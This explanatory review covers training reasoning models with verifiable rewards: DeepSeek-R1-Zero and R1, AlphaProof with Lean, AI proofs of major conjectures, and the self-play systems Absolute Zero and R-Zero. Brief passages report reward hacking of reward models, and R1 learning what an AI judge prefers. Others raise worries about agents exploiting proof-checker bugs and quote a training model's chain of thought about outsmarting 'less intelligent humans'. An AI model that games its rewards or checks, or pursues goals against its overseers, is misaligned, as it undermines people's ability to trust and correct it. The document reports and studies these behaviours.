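*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1, both trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL, without SFT. DeepSeek's researchers suspected human examples would restrict the model's search for ways to reason. They also thought human solutions often leave out important steps, such as reflecting on an approach or checking a result.

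Each question came in a short template that asked for the reasoning first and the answer second, each between its own pair of tags. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

- The accuracy reward depended on the final answer. A program compared mathematical answers with a key and ran code against test cases.
- The format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the correct tags.

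The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound. DeepSeek used no reward models because its researchers had seen language models learn to exploit them during long RL runs. They had also tried PRMs, which grade each step, but had trouble even defining a step in general reasoning. Labelling steps by hand would not scale, and labels from models were not always good enough.

Each training step used 512 attempts, 16 at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The paper describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which would require about 208,000 questions, but it lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions. This discrepancy affects estimates of how much the model learned from each human-supplied answer.

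The run took about 101,000 GPU hours, or $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That is less than the $310,000 estimated earlier for having people check PRM800K's 75,000 solutions, but the $202,000 excludes the cost of pretraining the base model and any failed experiments.

### Better scores and longer responses

During training, R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the majority answer from 16 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. On the hardest MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

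The competition took place before July 2024, when the base model's pretraining data ends, so that data may have included some of the problems. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a sequence of ten tokens with a test question, but acknowledges paraphrased versions could have remained. The finished R1 later solved 75% of the problems in AIME 2025, which makes it unlikely that memorised answers explain most of the result.

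The responses also grew much longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek did not reward length. R1-Zero increasingly checked its work, reconsidered steps and tried other approaches. DeepSeek counted words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. In one response, an intermediate version interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", then went back over the problem.

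The developers' choices may have caused some of this growth. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The length bias described by Liu and colleagues could also have contributed, but this is uncertain because DeepSeek's published formula does not divide by length.

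### Were the self-checks new?

R1-Zero's habit of checking its own work probably began in pretraining. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions with DeepSeek's template and found that, before any RL, it already wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero did this more often, but its responses with such phrases were not necessarily more accurate. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that a much smaller model also reflected on its reasoning after pretraining, but far less often than a version fine-tuned on R1's outputs.

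A base model's reasoning behaviours before RL also affect how much it improves. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compared two models of similar size on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Before RL, Qwen-2.5-3B often checked its work and backtracked, while Llama-3.2-3B rarely did either. Qwen then improved far more during RL. After the researchers trained Llama on text with these behaviours, RL improved it about as much as it had improved Qwen.

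*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied RL directly to a base model that almost never used the word. Accuracy on MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 cases "wait" remained nearly absent, and phrases such as "hold on" did not replace it. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it used "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Its low starting score was partly due to the prompt.

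The word usually came from training data. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released every stage of its training, "wait" was rare after the main part of pretraining. It rose to about 4 uses per thousand tokens during mid-training, a later phase that included reasoning traces. RL then raised it from about 5 uses per thousand tokens in the base model to 12.7. Much the same happened with R1-Zero, which also started from a base model that sometimes wrote "wait".

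These experiments count visible phrases, so they can miss cases where a model checks its work without writing that it is doing so. They still suggest that RL mostly strengthened a habit the base model already had, and that a model can make large gains without showing that habit. Whether RL can add abilities that a base model lacked is a separate question.

DeepSeek's best evidence that a model can improve without copying an existing reasoning model comes from Qwen2-Math-7B. It was released before OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, so its pretraining text could not have included o1's outputs. After about 10,000 steps of RL, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. It may still have learned from human writing to check its work.

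### What people still supplied

R1-Zero used no human-written reasoning traces after pretraining and no preference judgements. It still depended on the other four inputs.

| Human input | R1-Zero |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 14.8 trillion tokens, mainly from web pages and e-books |
| Tasks | About 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic |
| Reasoning traces | None after pretraining |
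| Answers or checkers | Answer keys, test cases and rules for the format |
| Preference judgements | None |
| Environments | Programs that ran code and scored answers |

DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model had seen many reasoning traces, because the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic data, but some of the web pages in the pretraining text contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero may therefore have learned indirectly from models that OpenAI had trained on human examples and preferences.

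A good base model was essential. When DeepSeek tried the same approach on its own models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and their responses grew longer but became repetitive. Similarly, GPT-2 was too weak to produce useful attempts for STaR.

DeepSeek used only questions whose answers a program could score. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. The science questions were all multiple choice, so the model could get some right by guessing. For some of the logic puzzles, people designed programs to generate the questions instead of writing each one themselves.

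People wrote none of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts. But DeepSeek says the method requires hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, and the first two came mostly from people.

### Why R1 brought human data back

R1-Zero solved difficult problems but was a poor assistant. It mixed English and Chinese in the same response, and its reasoning was hard to read. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a limit on the number of sentences, it scored 46.6%, below the base model's 58.6%. Rewarding correct answers had done little to train it to follow a user's other instructions.

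DeepSeek therefore started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages. The first was SFT on a few thousand reasoning traces, called cold-start data because they gave the model a starting point for RL. To make them, DeepSeek sampled several traces for each question from R1-Zero and kept the readable ones with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some in a more natural, conversational style, then a language model rewrote more by following their examples, and people checked the results.

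The annotators mainly shaped the style of the reasoning and did not have to solve the problems. Their style favored "I" where R1-Zero tended to write "we". DeepSeek says it wanted this lively style largely to make a better product, and warns that the style reflects its own design choices and could lead users to trust the model too much.

RL for reasoning came next, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered coding performance. DeepSeek then collected about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned the base model on them. About 600,000 were reasoning traces. To make these, DeepSeek sampled several responses from the previous stage's model and kept the correct ones, much as STaR had done. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. The last stage was more RL, which combined rewards for reasoning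 with rewards from models of human preferences.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA (graduate-level science) | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after cold-start SFT | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After RL for reasoning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
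| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

After the cold start, the model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 18.9 points lower on AIME. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small cold-start dataset. However, this model had never been through R1-Zero's RL, so it had not lost any ability. The base model scored 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's training, so a few thousand edited traces, which could not have been made without R1-Zero, produced most of the gain that had taken R1-Zero millions of attempts.

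After the later stages of training, R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME and was much better at competitive programming. But it still scored lower on GPQA and on a Chinese mathematics competition, where it got 78.8% compared with R1-Zero's 88.1%. Human preferences about style may have lowered these scores, as DeepSeek's original hypothesis would suggest. We can't tell from this experiment, because the two models also differed in their training data, rewards and length of training.

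DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train smaller models from other companies. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6% on AIME 2024 after SFT on these examples. The same base model reached only 47.0% after over 10,000 steps of RL. For smaller models, training on a stronger model's traces worked better than RL and took less compute.

### Where an answer key was not enough

For open-ended requests, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 preference pairs. The requests came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share them. DeepSeek used its general chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the responses in each pair four times, in random order. DeepSeek then averaged the results and discarded pairs without a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses to keep the reward model from favouring long ones.

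A separate reward model for safety learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. In longer runs, the helpfulness model's score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, the same kind of overoptimization that Gao and colleagues had measured. R1's AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1% to 87.6% in this stage, but GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, so the score partly measures how well R1 learned to produce answers that an AI judge prefers.

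For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, DeepSeek used human annotation to create training examples and limited RL to hundreds of steps. Human annotators also checked the model-written reasoning for some of the general examples. Rewarding only the final answer greatly reduced the need for human-annotated reasoning in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, but reduced it much less for other work.

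### Do developers still use human-written traces?

According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), SFT followed by RL became the dominant way to train reasoning models after R1. DeepSeek kept the SFT stage for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), training specialist models in separate fields, each with SFT followed by GRPO. It then used on-policy distillation instead of the final round of mixed RL.

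Researchers still disagree about how much the fine-tuning helps. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which SFT made later RL less effective. It also cites work in which plain SFT followed by RL gave the best results, once researchers fixed bugs in the training software that had made other methods look better.

The word "fine-tuning" does not reveal who wrote the examples. Reports from developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, suggest that much of the material now comes from other models or from a model's own successful attempts:

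- *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT on selected successful reasoning traces, including some that the model had found in preliminary RL runs.
- For coding and agent tasks, the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese model, built large numbers of environments in which a program could run and collected good attempts from them, as *GLM-5* (2026) explains.
- *Motif 3* (2026) relies mainly on datasets from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, with additional collected and synthetic data. An early version of the model also helped to find the decisions that had caused failed attempts, so that the developers could add corrected versions.
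- For the SFT stage of a family of open models, *K2-Horizon* (2026) used mainly DeepSeek-V4-Flash and another Chinese model, Kimi K3, to generate both the tasks and the attempts.

K2-Horizon's developers kept incorrect attempts in the main part of this training. STaR depended on filtering out such attempts, but keeping them is consistent with Du and colleagues' finding that traces with wrong answers taught a model just as well as traces with correct ones.

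Human-written traces may still be in use. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining "proprietary data curation" with augmentation to make up for a shortage of reasoning data in Korean. That description could include writing by people. Datasets such as Nemotron also draw on many earlier sources, so the original human contribution is hard to measure.

Human choices can also survive in traces that no person wrote. Kou and colleagues examined 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces and found that 13 had begun to use "wait", which their base models had not used. If models pick up wording this easily from other models' traces, the style that DeepSeek's annotators chose for a few thousand cold-start examples may well have spread to models whose developers hired no annotators.

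## AlphaProof: learning mathematics from a proof checker

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1-Zero's training because they are hard to check automatically. This is true of proofs in ordinary English, but a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Google DeepMind used such a program to train AlphaProof, with a training method that came from board games. Silver and Sutton offered AlphaProof as evidence for learning from experience.

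### AlphaGo Zero and the rules of Go

AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a world champion at Go, began by learning from thousands of human games. DeepMind (2017) wanted AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, to skip that step, since human knowledge may be "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable" for some problems.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave a new program, AlphaGo Zero, only the rules and had it play against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search through possible continuations used both outputs to choose a better move than the network would have picked alone. The researchers then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, which made the next round of searches stronger. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that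 had defeated a champion.

This worked without annotation because the rules of a game supply both the tasks and a perfect verifier. Every game starts from an empty board, each move creates a new position to solve, and the rules determine the winner. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Even two players who move at random will finish a game with a winner, so an untrained program still gets useful feedback. AlphaZero, a more general version, learned chess and shogi the same way.

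Unlike a board game, mathematics has no single starting position that leads to every problem, so somebody has to supply the problems. Random text is also almost never a valid proof, so an untrained model would get hardly any feedback. But mathematics does have strict rules about what counts as a proof.

### What Lean accepts and rejects

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and their proofs. Its kernel, a small central program, checks whether each proof establishes its statement. Here is a proof that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

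```lean
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line is the statement. The second takes a proof of P, named hp, and a proof of Q, named hq, and returns them in the opposite order. Small changes to the last part give different results:

| Last part of the proof | Result |
|---|---|
| `⟨hq, hp⟩` | Lean accepts it. |
| `⟨hp, hq⟩` | Lean rejects it, because hp proves P where the statement requires a proof of Q. |
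| `sorry` | Lean allows this placeholder for a missing proof, with a warning. AlphaProof's training environment rejects it. |

If the statement were that P *or* Q implies P *and* Q, Lean would reject every attempted proof, since P might be true and Q false. AlphaProof could then earn its reward by disproving the statement.

Lean checks the whole argument, so a correct answer reached by luck, such as by adding 4 and 2 in Beth's cookie problem, would earn no reward. However, the kernel can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Someone who mistyped the theorem above as "P and Q implies P and Q" would get a correct proof of a useless statement.

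### How AlphaProof learned

In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) first pretrained a 3-billion-parameter neural network on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, passing over the collection roughly 50 times. They then trained it with SFT on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, a large library of human-written definitions and proofs in Lean. Each example paired the state of an unfinished proof with the tactic, or proof command, that a person used next.

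AlphaProof then needed problems to practise on, but people had written few in Lean. The researchers had a version of Gemini, Google's language model, translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language. To train this translator, experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand and explained their reasoning for about 50 of them. The translator then generated more training examples in a loop like STaR's. The researchers kept a translation if AlphaProof could prove it equivalent to an expert's. The translator wrote many versions of each problem, producing about 80 million Lean statements.

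Many translations were wrong. On 50 Olympiad problems, the automatic translator succeeded 60% of the time with a single attempt, and only a third of the time in combinatorics. But a mistranslated problem is usually still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the attempt correctly either way. AlphaProof could therefore use unreliable automatic translations instead of careful human ones. Mistakes this common would ruin an answer key, because a wrong answer in the key rewards wrong solutions.

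In the main RL stage, a scheduling program chose statements and randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove each one. It favoured new statements and those that AlphaProof had solved on only some recent attempts. Every tactic cost one point, which encouraged short proofs. When a tactic split a goal into several parts, only the longest branch counted:

$$G(s)=-1+\min_i G(s_i)$$

Here G(s) is the total reward from state s onwards, and the s_i are the parts. If two parts need 3 and 5 more tactics, the total reward is −1 − 5 = −6. This encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

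AlphaProof found its proofs by tree search, as AlphaGo Zero had found its moves. At each state, the search follows the tactic with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a)=\gamma^{\,n_a-1}+c\,\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{N_a+1}$$

The first term favours tactics that seem close to finishing the proof. Here n_a is the estimated number of tactics still needed, and γ is slightly below 1. The second term favours tactics to which the network assigns a high probability, π, but which the search has rarely tried. N_a is the number of times the search has tried the tactic, and N is the total for all tactics at that state. The settings c and τ control how widely the search explores.

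Suppose γ = 0.9 and c = τ = 1, which are invented values, and the search has tried tactic A 15 times and tactic B once. A has a probability of 0.6 and seems to need 3 tactics, so it scores 0.81 + 0.15 = 0.96. B has a probability of 0.3 and seems to need 6, so it scores 0.59 + 0.60 = 1.19. The search tries B next, even though A looks better so far.

The researchers discarded failed attempts and trained the network on the steps of successful proofs and disproofs. Throughout RL, 10% of each training batch still came from human-written proofs in Mathlib.

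These counts differ from Silver and Sutton's rounded figures for human and generated proofs. The 300,000 human examples are single proof steps, and the 80 million are statements for AlphaProof to attempt. By the end of training, it had proved or disproved most of them.

### Practising on variants of one hard problem

If a long search failed, the researchers gave AlphaProof extra training on that one problem. Gemini wrote simpler, more general or otherwise related versions of it, guided by 791 examples of problems and variants. It then wrote more variants based on the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there were hundreds of thousands. The researchers used RL to train a copy of AlphaProof on these variants and the original problem. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time RL.

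The effect was large but took a lot of computing power. The table shows the share of problems solved on two tests. One has 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and the other has 189 from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. A TPU is Google's AI chip.

| Method | Computation per problem | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
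| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time RL | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time RL | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The result in the last row took 1,000 times as much computation as the result in the second. With test-time RL, AlphaProof solved over 70% of the IMO problems in algebra and number theory but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

Pretraining text may have included discussions of old competition problems, although the researchers removed Lean code from it. The 2024 IMO was a cleaner test because they stopped the main training before the problems came out. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold. Each of AlphaProof's solutions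 took two to three days, far longer than contestants have.

AlphaProof had help with the entry. Experts translated the five problems into Lean by hand, though in a side experiment the automatic translator also succeeded on the three that AlphaProof solved. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

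### What AlphaProof still took from people

Translating the problems into suitable training tasks took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than any other part of training after pretraining. The main RL stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days, and SFT on human proofs took only about 10 TPU-days.

| Human input | AlphaProof |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | About 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics |
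| Tasks | About 1 million problems in ordinary language, plus about 3,500 that people had translated into Lean |
| Reasoning traces | About 300,000 steps from human proofs, and about 50 explanations of how to translate a problem |
| Answers or checkers | Lean's kernel, and expert translations for training the translator |
| Preference judgements | None in training, though experts compared versions of the translator |
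| Environments | The Lean language and Mathlib, with about 100 extra theorems and some new tactics |

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, AlphaProof still used human proofs. The checker mainly removed the need for people to solve the training problems or grade the attempts. Since Lean can check a proof that no person has seen, this form of reward could in principle keep working beyond human knowledge.

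### Mathematics beyond what people knew

AlphaProof solved competition problems, which people had already solved. Hubert and colleagues considered research mathematics a much harder step because it also requires new concepts. Less than a year after their paper appeared, AI systems began proving major open conjectures.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time. On October 6, OpenAI released 377 more results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) explains that one of them proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine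 how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that every zero has real part 1/2, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

These proofs show that a language model trained on human text can go beyond what people know, at least in mathematics. They are much stronger evidence than AlphaProof's medal, because nobody could have written the solutions down for a model to copy. It is harder to say how much of the ability came from experience.

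### Who checked the proofs

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Nobody could have read it in a day, but *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the day after its release.

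Volunteers ran the proof through several independent checkers because the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers had spiked in 2026 (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, the same ones that AlphaProof's proofs could use. Breitner also built a new checker that comes with its own formal proof of correctness. Some people had worried that AI agents would exploit bugs in checkers to avoid writing a real proof, but Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to.

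People also had to check that the proof was of the right statement. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the human project that produced the statement and much of the underlying theory. The Navier–Stokes result shows why checking the statement matters. OpenAI published a Lean proof of that result too, but *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett) reports that it seems to qualify for the $1 million prize only through a controversial loophole.

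### Where the ideas came from

Mathematicians who studied the October proof found mostly familiar ideas. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist, told Quanta Magazine that it was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered. The connections between these ideas were new, so the model drew on human knowledge without being limited to it.

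The Riemann proof involved a person more directly. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge chose to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and found the right setting for them, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof builds on Stepanov's argument for a related problem. That argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point. Multiplicity is hard to imitate with whole numbers, and Claude suggested how long a chain of other constructions would need to be to replace it. Alpöge's timeline begins with one of OpenAI's October results, so the proof also drew on very recent AI mathematics.

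OpenAI's agents needed less guidance. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from one prompt to a single agent. People contributed to these proofs mostly beforehand, by developing the mathematics and training the model.

### What the laboratories disclose

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* includes ten summaries of the model's reasoning, statistics on the problems it attempted and estimates of the computation it used. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The release does not describe the model's training data or method, so outsiders can't tell how much of its ability came from RL and how much from human mathematics in its pretraining text.

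AlphaProof received its reward from Lean during training. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write it in Lean and verify it, according to the company's account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). Lean checked a finished proof in that case, so its use doesn't reveal how the model learned to find it.

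The Navier–Stokes proof may also have drawn on more recent human work. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent almost a year on related problems and had put their unpublished drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and says he got no answer. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company denied looking at the pair's private data but could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. There is no evidence that their drafts contributed to the proof. If they did, the human input would have included unpublished work by mathematicians who were already close to a solution.

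## Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own problems

AlphaProof didn't need people to grade its proofs, but it practised on about a million problems that people had written. R1-Zero depended on people for both its questions and the answers to them. Zhao and colleagues expected this dependence to limit RLVR. They also suggested that a model with superhuman ability might learn little from any question a person could set.

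The Absolute Zero Reasoner (2025) is a single language model that writes programming puzzles and then solves them. A program that runs Python code checks both the puzzles and the solutions. Running the code produces the answer, so the model can set a puzzle without knowing the answer, and nobody has to write an answer key.

### One program, three puzzles

Each puzzle is built around a triplet: a program, an input and the output that the program returns. The model writes the program and the input, and Python computes the output. Take this program, with the input [3, 4, 6]:

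```python
def f(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

It adds up the even numbers, so the output is 10. Hiding a different part of the triplet makes a different kind of puzzle.

| Puzzle | What the solver sees | What it must find | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [3, 4, 6] | The output | 10 |
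| Abduction | The program and 10 | An input | Any input that gives 10, such as [10] or [4, 6] |
| Induction | Some input-output pairs and a short description | The program | Any program that gives the right output for the hidden pairs |

For an induction puzzle, the model takes a program from its stock, generates several new inputs and describes the program in words. Python computes the outputs, and the solver gets the description and half of the input-output pairs. If those pairs show that [3, 4, 6] gives 10 and [1] gives 0, a program that adds up every number above 3 would fit both. But if a hidden pair has the input [5, 2] and the output 2, that program fails because it returns 5. The description helps the solver choose among the infinitely many programs that can fit the same few examples.

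The executor first runs each proposed program to confirm that it returns something without an error. A filter rejects programs that use packages capable of damaging the system. The executor then runs the program again and rejects it if the output has changed, since a program with random output has no single right answer. This second run takes little compute but doesn't catch every random program, since one that simulates a coin toss would pass half the time.

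Training began with one program, which returns its input unchanged. The model used it to write an initial stock of puzzles before any of its weights changed. In each later round, the model saw a few of its earlier deduction or abduction puzzles and was told to write something different. It then attempted the new puzzles, and reinforcement learning updated the same weights for both writing and solving.

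The update resembles GRPO, but it sorts responses into six groups by role and puzzle type. One group, for example, contains every attempt to solve a deduction puzzle. If these groups were pooled, a response's advantage on an abduction puzzle would depend partly on how easy the deduction puzzles were.

### What the proposer earns

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The reward for writing a puzzle depends on the solver's success rate, s, over several attempts:

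$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward, because a model has little to learn from a puzzle it always solves or never solves. With eight attempts, the reward is as follows:

| Successes out of 8 | Success rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
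| 8 | 1 | 0 |

The paper says this rewards tasks of moderate difficulty the most, but the formula gives the highest reward to the hardest puzzles that the model solves at least once. A puzzle solved in one of eight attempts receives nearly twice the reward of a puzzle solved in four of eight.

Chance makes the difference smaller in practice. A very hard puzzle will usually produce no successes at all and earn nothing. If the true probability of success is p, the average reward over many sets of n attempts is

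$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{propose}}]=(1-p)-(1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, the expected reward peaks at 0.65 when the success rate p is about 0.26. It is 0.50 when p is 0.5 and 0.07 when p is 0.01. With 64 attempts, the peak would move to a success rate of about 6%, so the difficulty that earns the most reward depends partly on how many attempts the researchers can run.

### Results, and a fair comparison with human data

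The main tests of model size used Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for programming. The overall score averages the coding and mathematics scores, and the gain is in percentage points.

| Parameters | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2% → 54.9% | 18.8% → 26.5% | 5.7 |
| 7 billion | 56.6% → 61.6% | 23.9% → 39.1% | 10.2 |
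| 14 billion | 60.0% → 63.6% | 20.2% → 43.0% | 13.2 |

Larger models gained more. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, although the models had practised only on code. Models that other researchers had trained with RLVR on curated coding problems gained an average of just 0.65 points in mathematics.

Some of this transfer may be the models learning to answer test questions properly. The 14-billion-parameter model started below the 7-billion one in mathematics, which suggests that the initial scores understate what the models could do. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary version trained to follow instructions, scored 37.0% in mathematics, not far below the 39.1% in the table.

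The 7-billion-parameter coder model scored 50.4% overall, 1.8 points above the best earlier model in the comparison, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. But the two had started from different models. When Zhao and colleagues applied their method to Qwen2.5-7B, the general model that Open-Reasoner-Zero had started from, it scored 46.8%, below Open-Reasoner-Zero's 48.6%. Curated data also did slightly better with Llama-3.1-8B, by 20.5% to 19.2%. The experiments show that training on self-set puzzles can come close to training on human problems, and sometimes beat it, but they don't show that it is generally better.

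The researchers also removed parts of the system, using the general 7-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 46.8% |
| No training of the proposer | 45.4% |
| No earlier puzzles shown to the proposer | 43.8% |
| No induction puzzles | 43.8% |
| Deduction puzzles only | 43.3% |

Training the proposer, which is the purpose of the learnability reward, added only 1.4 points. Variety seems to have mattered more, whether it came from having several kinds of puzzle or from showing the model what it had already written.

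In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) reran the system with models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The puzzles became harder during training, but the model's responses became less varied. When the researchers allowed many attempts per test problem, the original model did at least as well as the trained one.

### What "zero data" leaves in

The phrase "zero data" in the paper's full title is accurate for the RL stage, which used no human-written questions, solutions or answers. The seed program was so simple that it hardly counts, and the researchers say the model could have started without it, but people still contributed a lot in other ways.

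| Human input | Absolute Zero Reasoner |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The text behind Qwen2.5 or Llama |
| Tasks | Three puzzle types, the prompts and one seed program |
| Reasoning traces | None after pretraining |
| Answers or checkers | Python, the rules for comparing answers and the filters |
| Preference judgements | None |
| Environments | The Python executor |

Pretraining probably contributed the most. To propose a useful puzzle, the model must already be able to write working programs, which it learned largely from code written by people. The coder version started 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics but finished 0.7 points ahead after the same training. What a model had learned from human data therefore affected how much it could teach itself.

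The researchers also chose what kind of reasoning the model would practise. It could generate endless programs, but it could not switch to geometric proofs or historical evidence, or replace the three puzzle types with a fourth.

Safety was another reason that human supervision remained necessary. During training, the Llama version wrote in its chain of thought that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and say that such systems still need oversight. One strange passage is weak evidence of a dangerous goal, but it appeared while the model was training on puzzles that no person had chosen.

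### R-Zero: questions without an executor

Short Python puzzles cover a narrow range of reasoning. Some researchers have extended self-play to whole software repositories. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead removes the code executor, which leaves no outside check on the answers.

They made two copies of a base model. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer then serves as the answer key. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

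$$r=1-2\left|p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. A question on which five of the ten answers agree earns the full 1, and one on which nine agree earns 0.2. In each round, the Challenger wrote 8,000 questions, and the researchers kept those on which between three and seven answers agreed. This removed questions that were too easy and many that were badly worded.

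The project page for *R-Zero* reports that Qwen3-4B's average mathematics score rose from 42.6% to 48.1% in the first round, then to 48.4% and 49.1% in the next two. More than four-fifths of the gain came from the first round. The model reached 44.4% with questions from an untrained Challenger, so training the question writer made a clear difference in this system.

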